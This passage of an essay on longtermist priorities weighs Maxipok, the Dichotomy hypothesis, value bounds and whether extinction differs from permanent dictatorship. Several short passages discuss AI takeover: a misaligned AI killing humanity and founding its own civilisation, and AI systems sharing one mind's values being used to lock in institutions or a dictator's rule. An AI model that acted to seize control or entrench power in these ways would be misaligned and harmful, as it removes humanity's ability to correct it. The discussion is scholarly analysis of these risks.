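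The paper derives this version of Maxipok from Dichotomy by also assuming that people can meaningfully change the probability of landing in the low group, and that differences in value within a group are very small compared with the difference between the groups. Suppose the largest possible gain is 10 units and an action gains 9. If improving futures within a group can contribute at most 0.2 units, at least 8.8 must come from making catastrophe less likely.

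The paper calls these assumptions fairly innocuous, but that depends on what counts as a meaningful change. Suppose futures in the low group are worth nothing and those in the high group are worth between 99 and 100 units. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains about 1 unit, while making every good future 0.1 units better gains at most 0.1. But if people can cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, they gain about 0.01 units, and the small improvement to good futures may be worth nearly ten times as much. So the range of values within each group must be small compared with the value of the changes in risk that people can achieve.

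### Whether surviving civilisations converge

*Beyond Existential Risk* interprets Bostrom's point about convergence as the claim that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 per cent of the possible value would eventually achieve 90 per cent. Cotton-Barratt made a strong case for a similar view in an earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*. A civilisation has to make many decisions correctly to come near the best future, and it is extremely unlikely to do so by luck. So great futures almost always involve a process that systematically makes good decisions, and that process will probably get nearly everything right.

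For example, suppose a civilisation faces 20 decisions, and each mistake halves the value of its future. If it decides by tossing coins, it can expect about 0.3 per cent of the best possible value. If it decides correctly 99 per cent of the time, it can expect about 90 per cent. A civilisation that is right 80 per cent of the time can expect 12 per cent, which belongs to neither group. The argument therefore also needs a reason why few civilisations would stay at that level. Cotton-Barratt's reason is that people with good enough judgment would make sure their successors were at least as good at making decisions.

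Good reasoning doesn't guarantee good aims. The post mentions a thoughtful AI that wants only to make paperclips, and a dictatorship that reflects carefully but misses what is valuable. Either could last forever, and both fit a division into two groups, since their futures would mostly be worth little compared with a great one. But the post also allows a small chance of "hellish futures", which would form a third group. Under maxipok, hellish futures and empty ones both count as failures to avoid catastrophe.

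Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and care enough to bring it about. A surprising number of readers of its drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of doing so. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds this very implausible. A dictator might learn what is good and not care. If moral knowledge tends to change people's motives, a dictator might refuse to learn it for that reason.

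A more promising argument for convergence is based on rising wealth. Suppose people get utility *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) from spending *x* on themselves and *y* on moral causes. Each extra unit of personal spending adds less utility than the one before, while each extra unit of moral spending adds the same amount. If, for example, *U* = 100 ln *x* + 0.01*y*, a person stops increasing personal spending at 10,000 units. Someone with a million units then spends 99 per cent on moral causes, and someone with a billion spends 99.999 per cent. If people in the future are rich enough, even those who care only slightly about morality will spend nearly all their wealth on moral causes.

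This argument holds only if no selfish desire also keeps growing with wealth. Some people might want to live as long as possible or to collect as many galaxies as they can. One person's desire to be the richest person alive is satisfied once they succeed, but many people competing for first place could use up unlimited resources. And people who did spend their fortunes on moral causes might choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

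Forethought also estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion in total and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion a year their wealth would yield at a 5 per cent return. This is weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but billionaires can already buy nearly everything they could personally use, so the argument seems to imply that they would give more.

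Present agreement about morality is a poor guide too. Nearly everyone values health and money, but largely because these help with almost any aim. Once people have plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values achievement will want very different societies. The essay compares this with two people walking from the same place. Whatever directions they take, they are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

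The essay's main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they might seem so alien that people would refuse to act on them. If there aren't, there is no common truth for people to find when they reflect from different starting points. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which of the countless possible experiences are best, and each might regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

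These are good reasons to doubt that nearly all survivors reach a near-best future, but they don't show that futures vary continuously. If almost all survivors fall far short of a near-best future, futures could still fall into two groups, with most survivors in the lower one. MacAskill's estimates don't settle this either. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10 per cent, then lowered it slightly to between 5 and 10. A 7 per cent chance of the best future and a 93 per cent chance of a worthless one would give an expected value in that range and fit Dichotomy. A guaranteed future 7 per cent as good as the best would have the same expected value but wouldn't fit Dichotomy.

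### An upper limit on value

If value has a low enough upper limit, many different civilisations might come close to it without converging on anything. One such theory, bounded total utilitarianism, gives an outcome *o* the value

*V*(*o*) = *f*(Σ *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*))

Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*) is the wellbeing of individual *i* in that outcome, and *f* always increases but never exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose *f* is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off towards 1. If common-sense utopia has a total wellbeing of 2, its value is 0.96. A society with half that wellbeing has a value of 0.76, and one with a trillion times as much has a value of almost exactly 1.

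This theory matches the intuition that people shouldn't risk a wonderful society for a tiny chance of a much larger one. It also helps with the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. If value has a limit, the huge but very unlikely prizes can't add up to an infinite expected value.

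The limit supports Dichotomy, though, only if it lies in a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the present world isn't already close to it, or survival would add little value. In the example, a society with a tenth of common-sense utopia's wellbeing would be worth 0.2, which falls between the two groups.

It also matters whose wellbeing *f* adds up. If it includes everyone in the universe, the value of an action today depends on how well ancient societies and distant aliens fared, which *Beyond Existential Risk* considers absurd. And if there are vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so doubling humanity's contribution would roughly double its value, as if there were no limit.

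One can avoid this by limiting only the difference that humanity makes. But even then, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* shows that the result depends on how the theory combines good and bad. Suppose the limits are 1 and −1, one happy star system on its own is worth 0.5, one miserable system on its own is worth −0.5, and a civilisation fills 10<sup>22</sup> systems, of which one is miserable. If the theory applies the limits to the good and the bad separately, the good is worth nearly 1 and the bad −0.5, for a total of about 0.5. Without the miserable system the total would be nearly 1, and with many such systems it would be nearly zero, so futures would spread across that whole range.

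If the theory subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, one miserable star system makes almost no difference. This version does make good futures easy to reach, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out many galaxies of happiness. Adding one happy star system would then raise the value of the future from zero to half the maximum.

A lower limit on how bad a future can be is hard to defend in any case. Suppose the solar system is about to fill with beings in unbearable pain. People could build a machine that would probably end civilisation painlessly before this happens, but might instead make this hell ten times as large. If they should build it only when the risk of the larger hell is below 10 per cent, the larger hell must be ten times as bad. One could repeat this reasoning for still larger hells, so badness would have no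 limit.

If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, bad futures can differ enormously in value, and making one of them less bad could be the best thing anyone can do. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth nearly the upper limit of 1, and one solar system of misery is worth −1. Filling every reachable star system with misery would be worth about −10<sup>22</sup>. If the chance of that exceeds one in 10<sup>22</sup>, humanity's survival has negative expected value, and following Maxipok by promoting it would be a mistake.

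A reader of *Against Maxipok* thought such futures very unlikely, except where someone creates suffering as a threat, because beings who preferred death could end their lives. This argument has some force for free adults with advanced technology, but much less for animals, prisoners or minds running on someone else's computer. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a future would be far above the level at which the theory implies that extinction is better than survival.

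### Uses of resources that are far better than the rest

Dichotomy might hold even if societies don't converge and value has no limit. If the best way of using matter and energy is thousands of times better than nearly all the others, a civilisation either adopts it and creates a great deal of value or does something else and creates almost none by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls what this best use produces "valorium". If only pleasure mattered, for example, valorium might be whatever kind of computation produces the most pleasure per joule.

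The paper defines this "extremity of the best" in terms of the ways in which future people are likely to use resources, leaving out uses with no value or negative value. The very best uses are those with at least 90 per cent of the efficiency of the use at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the average efficiency of the other uses is less than a thousandth of the average efficiency of the very best.

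People don't arrange matter at random, so even if almost every possible arrangement is worthless, it doesn't follow that possible futures fall into two groups. General Motors, for example, reliably makes working cars even though almost no arrangement of metal is one.

Better evidence comes from extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought might be worth ten years of his life. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is suggestive, but a factor of a thousand requires about ten doublings, and Forethought doubts that Russell or Dostoevsky would really have made the trade.

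There is also evidence that the intensity of an experience grows more slowly than the stimulus that causes it. Under the Weber–Fechner law, the felt strength of a light or sound rises only with the logarithm of its physical strength, and some pleasant feelings seem to behave similarly. But the law might hold within each kind of experience even if some kinds are vastly better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet either may be far better than eating ice cream.

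In another test, people choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten neutral years. Anyone who prefers the guarantee and goes by expected value is treating the best possible experience as less than a thousand times better than the best they have known. But they may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Evolution may also have limited how good human experience can be. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few minutes by being eaten, but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so selection for agony was stronger than selection for equally intense joy. Other kinds of mind might not have this imbalance.

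*Beyond Existential Risk* remains agnostic about whether typical uses of resources are only a thousandth as good as the best. *No Easy Eutopia* considers it likely that a few uses are much better than the rest, but the two positions are compatible because this claim requires a much smaller gap. If typical uses were 5 per cent as good as the best, a civilisation would have to aim carefully to achieve even half of the possible value. But 5 per cent is fifty times one-thousandth, and a spread of futures worth between 5 and 50 per cent of the possible value wouldn't fit Dichotomy.

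### When different groups divide the resources

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else, one civilisation might produce both. Suppose that groups who want to make valorium control 30 per cent of the star systems, and the rest produce only a thousandth as much value per system. The future is then about 30 per cent as valuable as the best possible one, and each extra percentage point of territory for the valorium-makers raises that figure by nearly 1 percentage point. *Beyond Existential Risk* presents such a division as a general problem for Dichotomy. The division also undermines the argument from convergence, because some groups may converge on a near-best society while others never do. Individuals can also divide their own budgets between valorium and other things.

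People might affect the shares by making better moral views slightly more common before space settlement begins. A shift from 30 to 31 per cent would be a trajectory change, since it is far too small to count as avoiding an existential catastrophe.

*Beyond Maxipok* accepts that a divided universe could fall between the two groups, but considers this less likely because groups can trade. Forethought gives an example in which most people want common-sense utopia and a small minority want as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, so both would get nearly everything they want.

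Trade helps much less if both sides want every galaxy. Suppose each has a very specific idea of the best use of resources and always values twice the resources twice as much. Neither can then give up territory without a proportional loss, and no single use of a galaxy is likely to satisfy both. The essay makes a rough guess about how much the right side would control before any trade. People with the relevant altruistic preferences might be ten times as common among those whose desires keep growing with resources as they are in the whole population. If they were one in 100 of the population, they would make up about a tenth of that group. If they controlled a tenth of the territory and no trade were possible, the future would be worth roughly 10 per cent of the best.

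Bargaining can also make things worse. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. On many moral views, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

The reader of *Against Maxipok* who thought futures full of misery very unlikely also argued that division might support Dichotomy if there were enough groups. Suppose each group independently has a 30 per cent chance of making valorium. With ten groups of equal size, the total share could easily be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent. With 10,000 groups, it would almost always be between 29 and 31 per cent. Futures without extinction would then be nearly identical in value, so the best course would be to prevent extinction before the groups separate.

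Such futures fall into two groups, even though the better group achieves only 30 per cent of what is possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that Dichotomy would also hold if every surviving society converged on the same mediocre form. However, societies in different territories would not be independent if they all inherited the same early laws or relied on similar AI advisers. A shared mistake or improvement could then change the value of every territory at once.

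A narrow spread doesn't make the average unimportant either. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 0.003 of the best future's value, because the future it saves is worth only 0.3. Raising every group's chance of making valorium from 30 to 31 per cent gains 0.008. The reader thought that the average would be hard to influence. If so, preventing extinction may still be the better choice, but that depends on how hard each task is, which the smooth total doesn't establish.

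### Averaging over different theories

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how much better the best uses of resources are than others. This uncertainty seems to count against Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories. On one, the future has an even chance of being worth 0 or 1. On the other, it is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Averaging the two theories gives a 25 per cent chance of 0, a 25 per cent chance of 1 and a 50 per cent chance spread evenly over the values between, so possible futures no longer fall into just two groups.

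*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this argument "too quick", because it assumes that the best future is equally valuable on both theories. If the best future is instead worth 1,000 on the first theory and only 1 on the second, every future on the second theory is close to zero on the common scale. The average then has a 25 per cent chance of 1,000 and a 75 per cent chance of 1 or less, which fits Dichotomy again. So a supporter of Dichotomy can accept the uncertainty and argue that more is at stake if Dichotomy is true.

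The paper checks whether this works for each of the three arguments:

- *Convergence.* One might think that societies converge only if there are objective moral truths, and that more is at stake if there are. But even if such truths exist, people might ignore them or arrange never to hear the arguments for them, so the existence of moral truths wouldn't make convergence likely.
- *An upper limit.* The paper considers five ways of putting different moral theories on a common scale, such as making them agree about the difference between the best and worst outcomes, or about how bad it is to stub a toe. None of these makes the best outcome better on a theory with a low upper limit than on one without.
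- *Extremely good uses.* Here two of the five methods do give the desired result. If the theories agree about the badness of a stubbed toe, for example, the best outcome is far better on a theory that makes valorium extremely efficient.

The reasoning behind the last result creates a problem. If a theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary uses gets extra weight because of its stakes, one on which it is a hundred thousand times better should get even more. The more extreme theory would dominate unless someone considered it at least a hundred times less likely, and according to the paper there is no good reason for such confidence. The same reasoning applies to a ten-billion-fold theory and to every theory beyond it, so the expected value of the best use is not finite. The division of resources would also remain a problem, since groups could still share the universe.

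Comparisons between theories can change decisions as well as the shape of the distribution. Forethought compares two options, using a mix of theories with and without limits on value:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 5 per cent | 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 0 |
| Ambitious option | 70 per cent | 0 | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |

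If all the theories agree about the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future, the cautious option is much better, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If the theories are instead compared in pairs, using outcomes on which each pair seems to agree, the ambitious option is much better. Philosophers have no agreed way to choose between these methods. The simple average is therefore weak evidence against Dichotomy, but its supporters can't rely much on higher stakes until they defend a particular method of comparison.

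### Whether a rule of thumb can be false

Cotton-Barratt objected to the way *Against Maxipok* discusses what follows "if Maxipok is false". Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can work well or badly compared with other rules the same people might follow, but it can't be true or false. A stronger claim, that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle, can be false. Cotton-Barratt thought Bostrom's writing sometimes supported this claim, and had argued against it too.

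This is a fair criticism of the precise version, which is a claim about near-best actions. One can refute that claim by finding high-stakes decisions in which a near-best action does little to reduce existential risk. But finding some exceptions doesn't show that people would do better on the whole by looking for them. Cotton-Barratt wanted practical guidance for finding better actions and an argument that following it would work better than following Maxipok.

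The precise version of Maxipok doesn't guarantee that Maxipok is a good rule either. Even if every near-best action greatly reduces existential risk, some actions that reduce it just as much might be poor. Suppose two actions each have an existential impact of 9 units, but one also makes surviving futures worse by 5 units. Someone using Maxipok would rank them equally. Dichotomy and its supporting assumptions would rule out such a pair.

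Cotton-Barratt also found the paper's Dichotomy implausibly strong and suggested a weaker version. In this version, most possible lock-ins that would predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would be without any lock-in, and so would count as existential catastrophes. There could be exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't, but the weaker version might still hold often enough to guide many decisions.

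The weaker claim is more plausible and avoids many of the objections to the original. But it counts kinds of lock-in without weighing them by their probability. For example, there might be ten possible lock-ins, of which at most one will happen. Nine have a 1 per cent chance each and would destroy 95 per cent of the future's value, while the tenth has a 20 per cent chance and would destroy half. Nine of the ten are existential catastrophes, as the weaker claim requires, but their combined expected loss is about 8.6 per cent of the future's value, compared with 10 per cent for the tenth.

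Another commenter defended Maxipok as a basis for cooperation, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. This argument supports a rule against extinction more clearly than it supports Maxipok, which also covers futures in which humanity survives but most of the potential value is lost. Those governments would disagree about which futures these are.

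The alternative in *Beyond Existential Risk* is to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". People would need shared values to follow this rule together, though they could agree to postpone some permanent decisions before agreeing on what to decide. A reader of the newsletter version of *Against Maxipok* objected that nobody knows whether slowing AI development would reduce existential risk or leave the most careless developers in the lead. The problem affects both rules, because it is just as hard to tell whether a delay would give people time to choose better institutions or let someone else choose for them.

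## What still sets extinction apart

One argument for putting extinction first doesn't depend on Dichotomy. Even if surviving futures vary smoothly in value, people may be unable to influence which one comes about, because the effects of their actions fade or become impossible to predict. On this argument, extinction is an exception. If that is right, extinction differs importantly from a permanent dictatorship, although the broad definitions class both as existential catastrophes.

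### The rule that follows if everything else washes out

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use "persistence skepticism" for the view that only the extinction of human-originating civilisation has a lasting effect on how good the future is. On this view, world wars, global dictatorships and changes in moral outlook might matter enormously for centuries, but the future would eventually be about as good, on average, as it would have been without them.

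This view seems to support Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi answer that it supports only a narrower rule, Max-PS, which is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. Someone following Max-PS would drop AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), even though Ord gives it the highest priority in *The Precipice*. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, which would still have originated with humans. Under Max-PS, alignment would matter only if misaligned systems were likely to destroy themselves as well.

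One could keep alignment on the list by judging that an AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one, but this judgment concerns the quality of a surviving civilisation, not whether one survives. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept such a judgment about AI while refusing to judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. A sceptic could reply that human-run futures resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI's. That may be true of the American and Chinese futures, but it is much less plausible for a free society and a harsh dictatorship, even though humans would run both.

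Max-PS also leads to dangerous choices about dictatorship. Suppose a free world has a 2 per cent chance of extinction this century, and a harsh world regime would cut that to 1 per cent. Max-PS implies choosing the regime. If a free future is worth 100 units and permanent rule by the regime is worth 2, this is a mistake unless the regime has at least about a 99 per cent chance of being temporary.

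### Why extinction doesn't escape the problem entirely

The idea of washing out combines two worries. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates "rapid diminution", in which effects don't last, from "washing out" proper, in which they may last but nobody can predict them. In the earlier example, someone helped a stranger across the road and a descendant of the stranger became a dictator, a lasting effect that nobody could have foreseen.

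Webb (2021) models the problem of prediction in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*. In the model, an altruist receives signals about how much good an intervention will do, and signals about the more distant future are noisier. If the noise grows fast enough, even an effect that lasts forever has a finite expected value, which may be smaller than the value of helping people now.

Extinction ranks high on persistence because it is irreversible. But the value of preventing it depends on how the species would fare if it survived and on what would happen without it, and both are hard to predict. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available now, including one that prevents extinction, will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead.

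In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a planet with people and other thriving species produces, in round figures, 100 units of value a year. The same planet without people produces 1 unit, and a planet that people have wrecked while destroying themselves produces half a unit. If humanity is bound to destroy itself in 10,000 years, the next billion years are worth about 500 million units. If people die out peacefully now, those years are worth a billion units. Schwitzgebel doesn't recommend peaceful extinction, but uses the example to show how easily one can build a plausible case for the opposite of what longtermists advise.

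The example relies heavily on assuming that humanity is doomed. Even a 1 per cent chance of surviving the whole billion years would reverse the result. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and adds that a gentler intelligent species might evolve after humans died out, and might last longer than humans would have.

MacAskill also takes seriously the possibility that another civilisation would replace humanity. If humans died out but most other mammals didn't, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If both chances are one half, the chance that the region stays empty is one in four. Preventing human extinction is then worth 75 per cent less than it first appears, provided the replacements would be as good as humanity.

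A dictatorship that spread through space could leave no room for replacements. On the same figures, extinction leaves an expected 75 units out of 100, while the harsh dictatorship leaves 2. The figures rest on very uncertain guesses about evolution and aliens, but if those guesses are roughly right, the dictatorship is the more permanent loss.

### How long a dictatorship would have to last

To match extinction in a world without replacements, a regime would have to be extraordinarily stable. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of falling each century, it would last about 100,000 years on average, or 0.01 per cent of a billion-year future. To hold power for most of that future, its chance of falling would have to be around one in ten million per century. No past dictatorship gives any reason to expect such stability.

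MacAskill answers that the instability of the past need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles. Rulers have lost control because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, or were overthrown by rebels, foreign enemies or the effects of new inventions. Advanced technology might remove all these causes.

#### Institutions that AI enforces

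Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Their argument has three parts:

1. *Preserving values.* A written constitution leaves many cases unclear. An institution could instead store a whole artificial mind, and consult it about new situations. Digital error correction would keep the copy accurate.
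2. *Carrying them out.* AI systems with the same values would do every job the institution needs, so it wouldn't depend on people whose loyalty might waver.
3. *Preventing disruption.* If the institution began with military and economic dominance, it could watch possible rivals and stop them from building weapons or leaving for other planets.

MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. If such a regime could design the next generation, it could make people who sincerely approved of it, and might not need to spy on them.

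The main difficulty is that an institution has to keep learning to survive, and learning may change its values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which new experiences sometimes shift. AI systems might work the same way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restoring an original copy of the AI for every important decision, or letting many systems with slightly different histories vote. A very cautious institution could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress. But if it stopped progress too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Schwitzgebel similarly objects that a rigid system might fail to respond to problems its founders hadn't foreseen.

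This objection lowers the probability of permanent rule, but not to a negligible level. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any unwanted internal drift, although they say little about whether anyone would build such an institution. If a new regime had an even chance of having solved the problem, and would otherwise fall fairly soon, its takeover would still cut the expected value of the future from 100 units to 51.

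#### Star systems that nobody can conquer

Lock-in could also happen without a single ruler. MacAskill and Assadi think a group that holds a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker. Targets light-years away are hard to hit, and defenders could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first division of space could therefore last indefinitely. If settlers kept whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups at the time would keep their advantage, and an auction would favour the richest. A dictator who controlled a third of the star systems might rule them for as long as those systems could support life.

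Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay from Beren's Blog that supports this view for wars between galaxies. An invading fleet must carry extra fuel to brake on arrival. The braking could take thousands of years, with the exhaust pointing straight at the defenders. But the essay also notes that projectiles need much less energy because they don't have to stop. Destroying a distant settlement may therefore be far easier than conquering it.

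JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that at the limits of technology, no defence will be able to prevent destruction. The main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space falls into a more stable state and the change spreads outwards at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. If there were hundreds of thousands of independent settlements, one might eventually start it. A threat to destroy captured territory wouldn't deter an attacker who wanted destruction. A commenter replied that a superintelligence would by then govern the settlements and keep backups elsewhere. Backups would help against most weapons but not vacuum decay.

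Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible. If it is, it might destroy the dictator's third of the star systems, but it would destroy everyone else's territory too, so the result would be extinction rather than a fresh start. The settlements most likely to survive would be those under an authority strong enough to prevent anyone from triggering vacuum decay, and such an authority would itself be a form of lock-in.

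### Nobody left to change course

MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill doesn't limit lock-in to states that society cannot leave, because in some of the most important cases the people in power, such as a dictator who could step down, are able to change things but never do. Finnveden and colleagues instead say that a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. By this definition, a dictatorship could fall and still have a permanent effect if every later government inherited its values.

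If all intelligent life from Earth went extinct, no one from Earth could reverse the loss, whereas under a dictatorship at least the dictator could. This is a difference in kind, but it matters only insofar as someone might actually change course. If the chance that the dictator ever does so is one in a million, that option adds almost nothing to the expected value of the future. For setting priorities, then, extinction and dictatorship differ in permanence only by degree.

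### Recognising extinction without a theory of value

Another reason to treat extinction separately is that people can identify it without first agreeing on what makes a future good. Greaves calls a definition "purely descriptive" if it uses no evaluative concepts. She finds that the only existing definitions of existential catastrophe that qualify are those based on premature extinction.

Even these require choices that depend partly on values, such as whether extinction means the end of a species or of intelligent, sentient life. Greaves's finished definition contains no value terms, but she includes intelligence and sentience because she takes them to be what makes humans matter so much from an impartial point of view. Someone who thought humans mattered because God created them, or because of their shared history, might define extinction as the end of the species instead.

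Greaves's own discussion suggests an awkward case, in which an AI without feelings kills everyone and a century later creates vast numbers of happy beings. One could call this an extinction, because there would be no sentient life from Earth during that century. Yet Greaves points out that such a takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, because the later beings might live very well.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages, such as suiting scientific settings that discourage openly evaluative language. Greaves isn't convinced, since scientists could leave the general concept evaluative and study particular scenarios, such as lock-in through AI, in neutral terms. One can also replace part of an evaluative definition with a description of the cases one thinks most important. But that choice depends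 on one's beliefs, and someone with different beliefs may think the description misses what matters.

A permanent dictatorship can also be identified without a theory of value. A historian could check, at least in retrospect, whether one group controlled all the world's armed forces and nobody ever removed it. Deciding whether the dictatorship is a catastrophe does require a theory of value, but so does deciding whether extinction is one. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation is descriptive as well. So the ability to identify an event without value judgments doesn't distinguish extinction from other lasting losses.

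Extinction still stands apart because its description tells us so much about what the future would contain. If all intelligent, sentient life from Earth ends for good, everyone can agree that its future contains no happiness, suffering, knowledge or art. Knowing that a dictatorship is permanent tells us far less, because so much depends on what the dictator wants. To compare extinction with survival, people still have to judge what survival would be worth, but they don't have to work out what kind of extinction it would be. This difference in kind is useful to forecasters, because a question about the chance of extinction can have a clear answer without the scale of badness that a question about a "bad" dictatorship would need.

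### What people with different values can agree to prevent

People who disagree may also find it easier to unite against extinction, which one commenter on *Against Maxipok* saw as a basis for cooperation between rival powers. For example, Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. The two queens could not have agreed on how the English should worship, but they would presumably have worked together to prevent the death of everyone in England.

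People can also oppose extinction for very different reasons. A utilitarian may regret the happiness that would never exist. Greaves cites work suggesting that extinction might be enormously bad on other grounds, including those of Thomism, the philosophical tradition of Thomas Aquinas. Utilitarians and Thomists can fund a defence against asteroids together without first agreeing on why extinction would be bad.

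The agreement isn't universal. Extinction may be no loss on the suffering-focused views, and Greaves notes that it is unclear what person-affecting views imply. Roughly, on these views an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist may not be worse off. A person-affecting view might give little reason to object if everyone freely chose to have no children.

That example suggests that much of the agreement is about killing. A virus that killed everyone would horrify people with almost any values, but so would one that killed 99 per cent. As Parfit thought, most people see less difference between those two outcomes than longtermists do. A coalition against deadly pandemics could therefore be very broad, even if many of its members had no special concern about extinction. Far fewer people would join a coalition based only on the view that a painless and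 voluntary end would be a tragedy.

Almost everyone rejects some futures in which humanity survives. Few people would defend a permanent regime that tortured its enemies for entertainment, and many of those who don't mind extinction would still oppose such a regime. More people may therefore oppose the worst dictatorships than would oppose a painless extinction. MacAskill considers this kind of torture more likely under a global dictator than under an average person with the same power, because people who seize power are more often sadistic or psychopathic.

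Dictatorship has a potential winner, which violent extinction usually doesn't. Suppose two groups each value permanent rule by their own side at 100 units, permanent rule by the other side at 2, and a shared free world at 60. If each has an even chance of winning a struggle for permanent rule, the struggle is worth 51 units to each, so both prefer to share. If one group's chance rises to 80 per cent, the struggle is worth about 80 units to that group, which then has a reason not to share. MacAskill notes that people may even feel a duty to entrench their own values, for fear that a fascist or communist regime will take over later. Both groups would still lose from extinction, whatever their chances of winning the struggle.

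The difference is one of degree, because it depends on what the groups want and how confident they are. A group that thought its rival's permanent rule would be worse than extinction might accept some risk of extinction to prevent it. Groups that were unsure who would win could agree in advance that nobody should rule permanently, and AI might help them enforce the agreement. But MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such an agreement could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

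## How the wording changes surveys, laws and public argument

Forecasters can ask a clear question about extinction, but many surveys, laws and campaigns refer to "existential" risk instead, or combine extinction with other outcomes. Most people who answer these surveys or read these laws have never seen Bostrom's or Ord's definition, so they have to infer the meaning from the wording.

### What people take "existential" to mean

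People often call a threat existential when it doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. Many called COVID-19 existential, although *The existential risk space of climate change* points out that the large majority of people suffered only a loss of well-being. The same paper compares how different groups think about existential risk from climate change. Researchers who study global catastrophes use the term to mean a worldwide loss of potential, a collapse or extinction. Climate activists also talk about collapse, but often to argue that society must change fundamentally. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, concentrates on less extreme risks, including local threats to people's income, identity and culture.

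Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter wrote "The ordinary meaning of existential risk" to find out how people ordinarily understand and use the term, and how that might inform lawmakers. The Legal Priorities Project, the research group where both worked, gave this as the aim in its annual report for 2022, which listed the paper as under review. Ordinary usage could matter in court, because judges often give a word its ordinary meaning if a statute doesn't define it. Whether a law requiring an agency to reduce "existential risks" covers a permanent dictatorship could depend on how ordinary readers use the phrase.

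Specialists also define "existential risk" differently. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the philosopher Émile Torres noted in 2015 that CSER's website defined it as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species", while Bostrom's formal definition refers to intelligent life that began on Earth. Torres imagined humanity dying out in a long volcanic winter that chimpanzees survived. This would clearly be an existential catastrophe under CSER's wording, but under Bostrom's the answer may depend on whether chimpanzees count as intelligent life.

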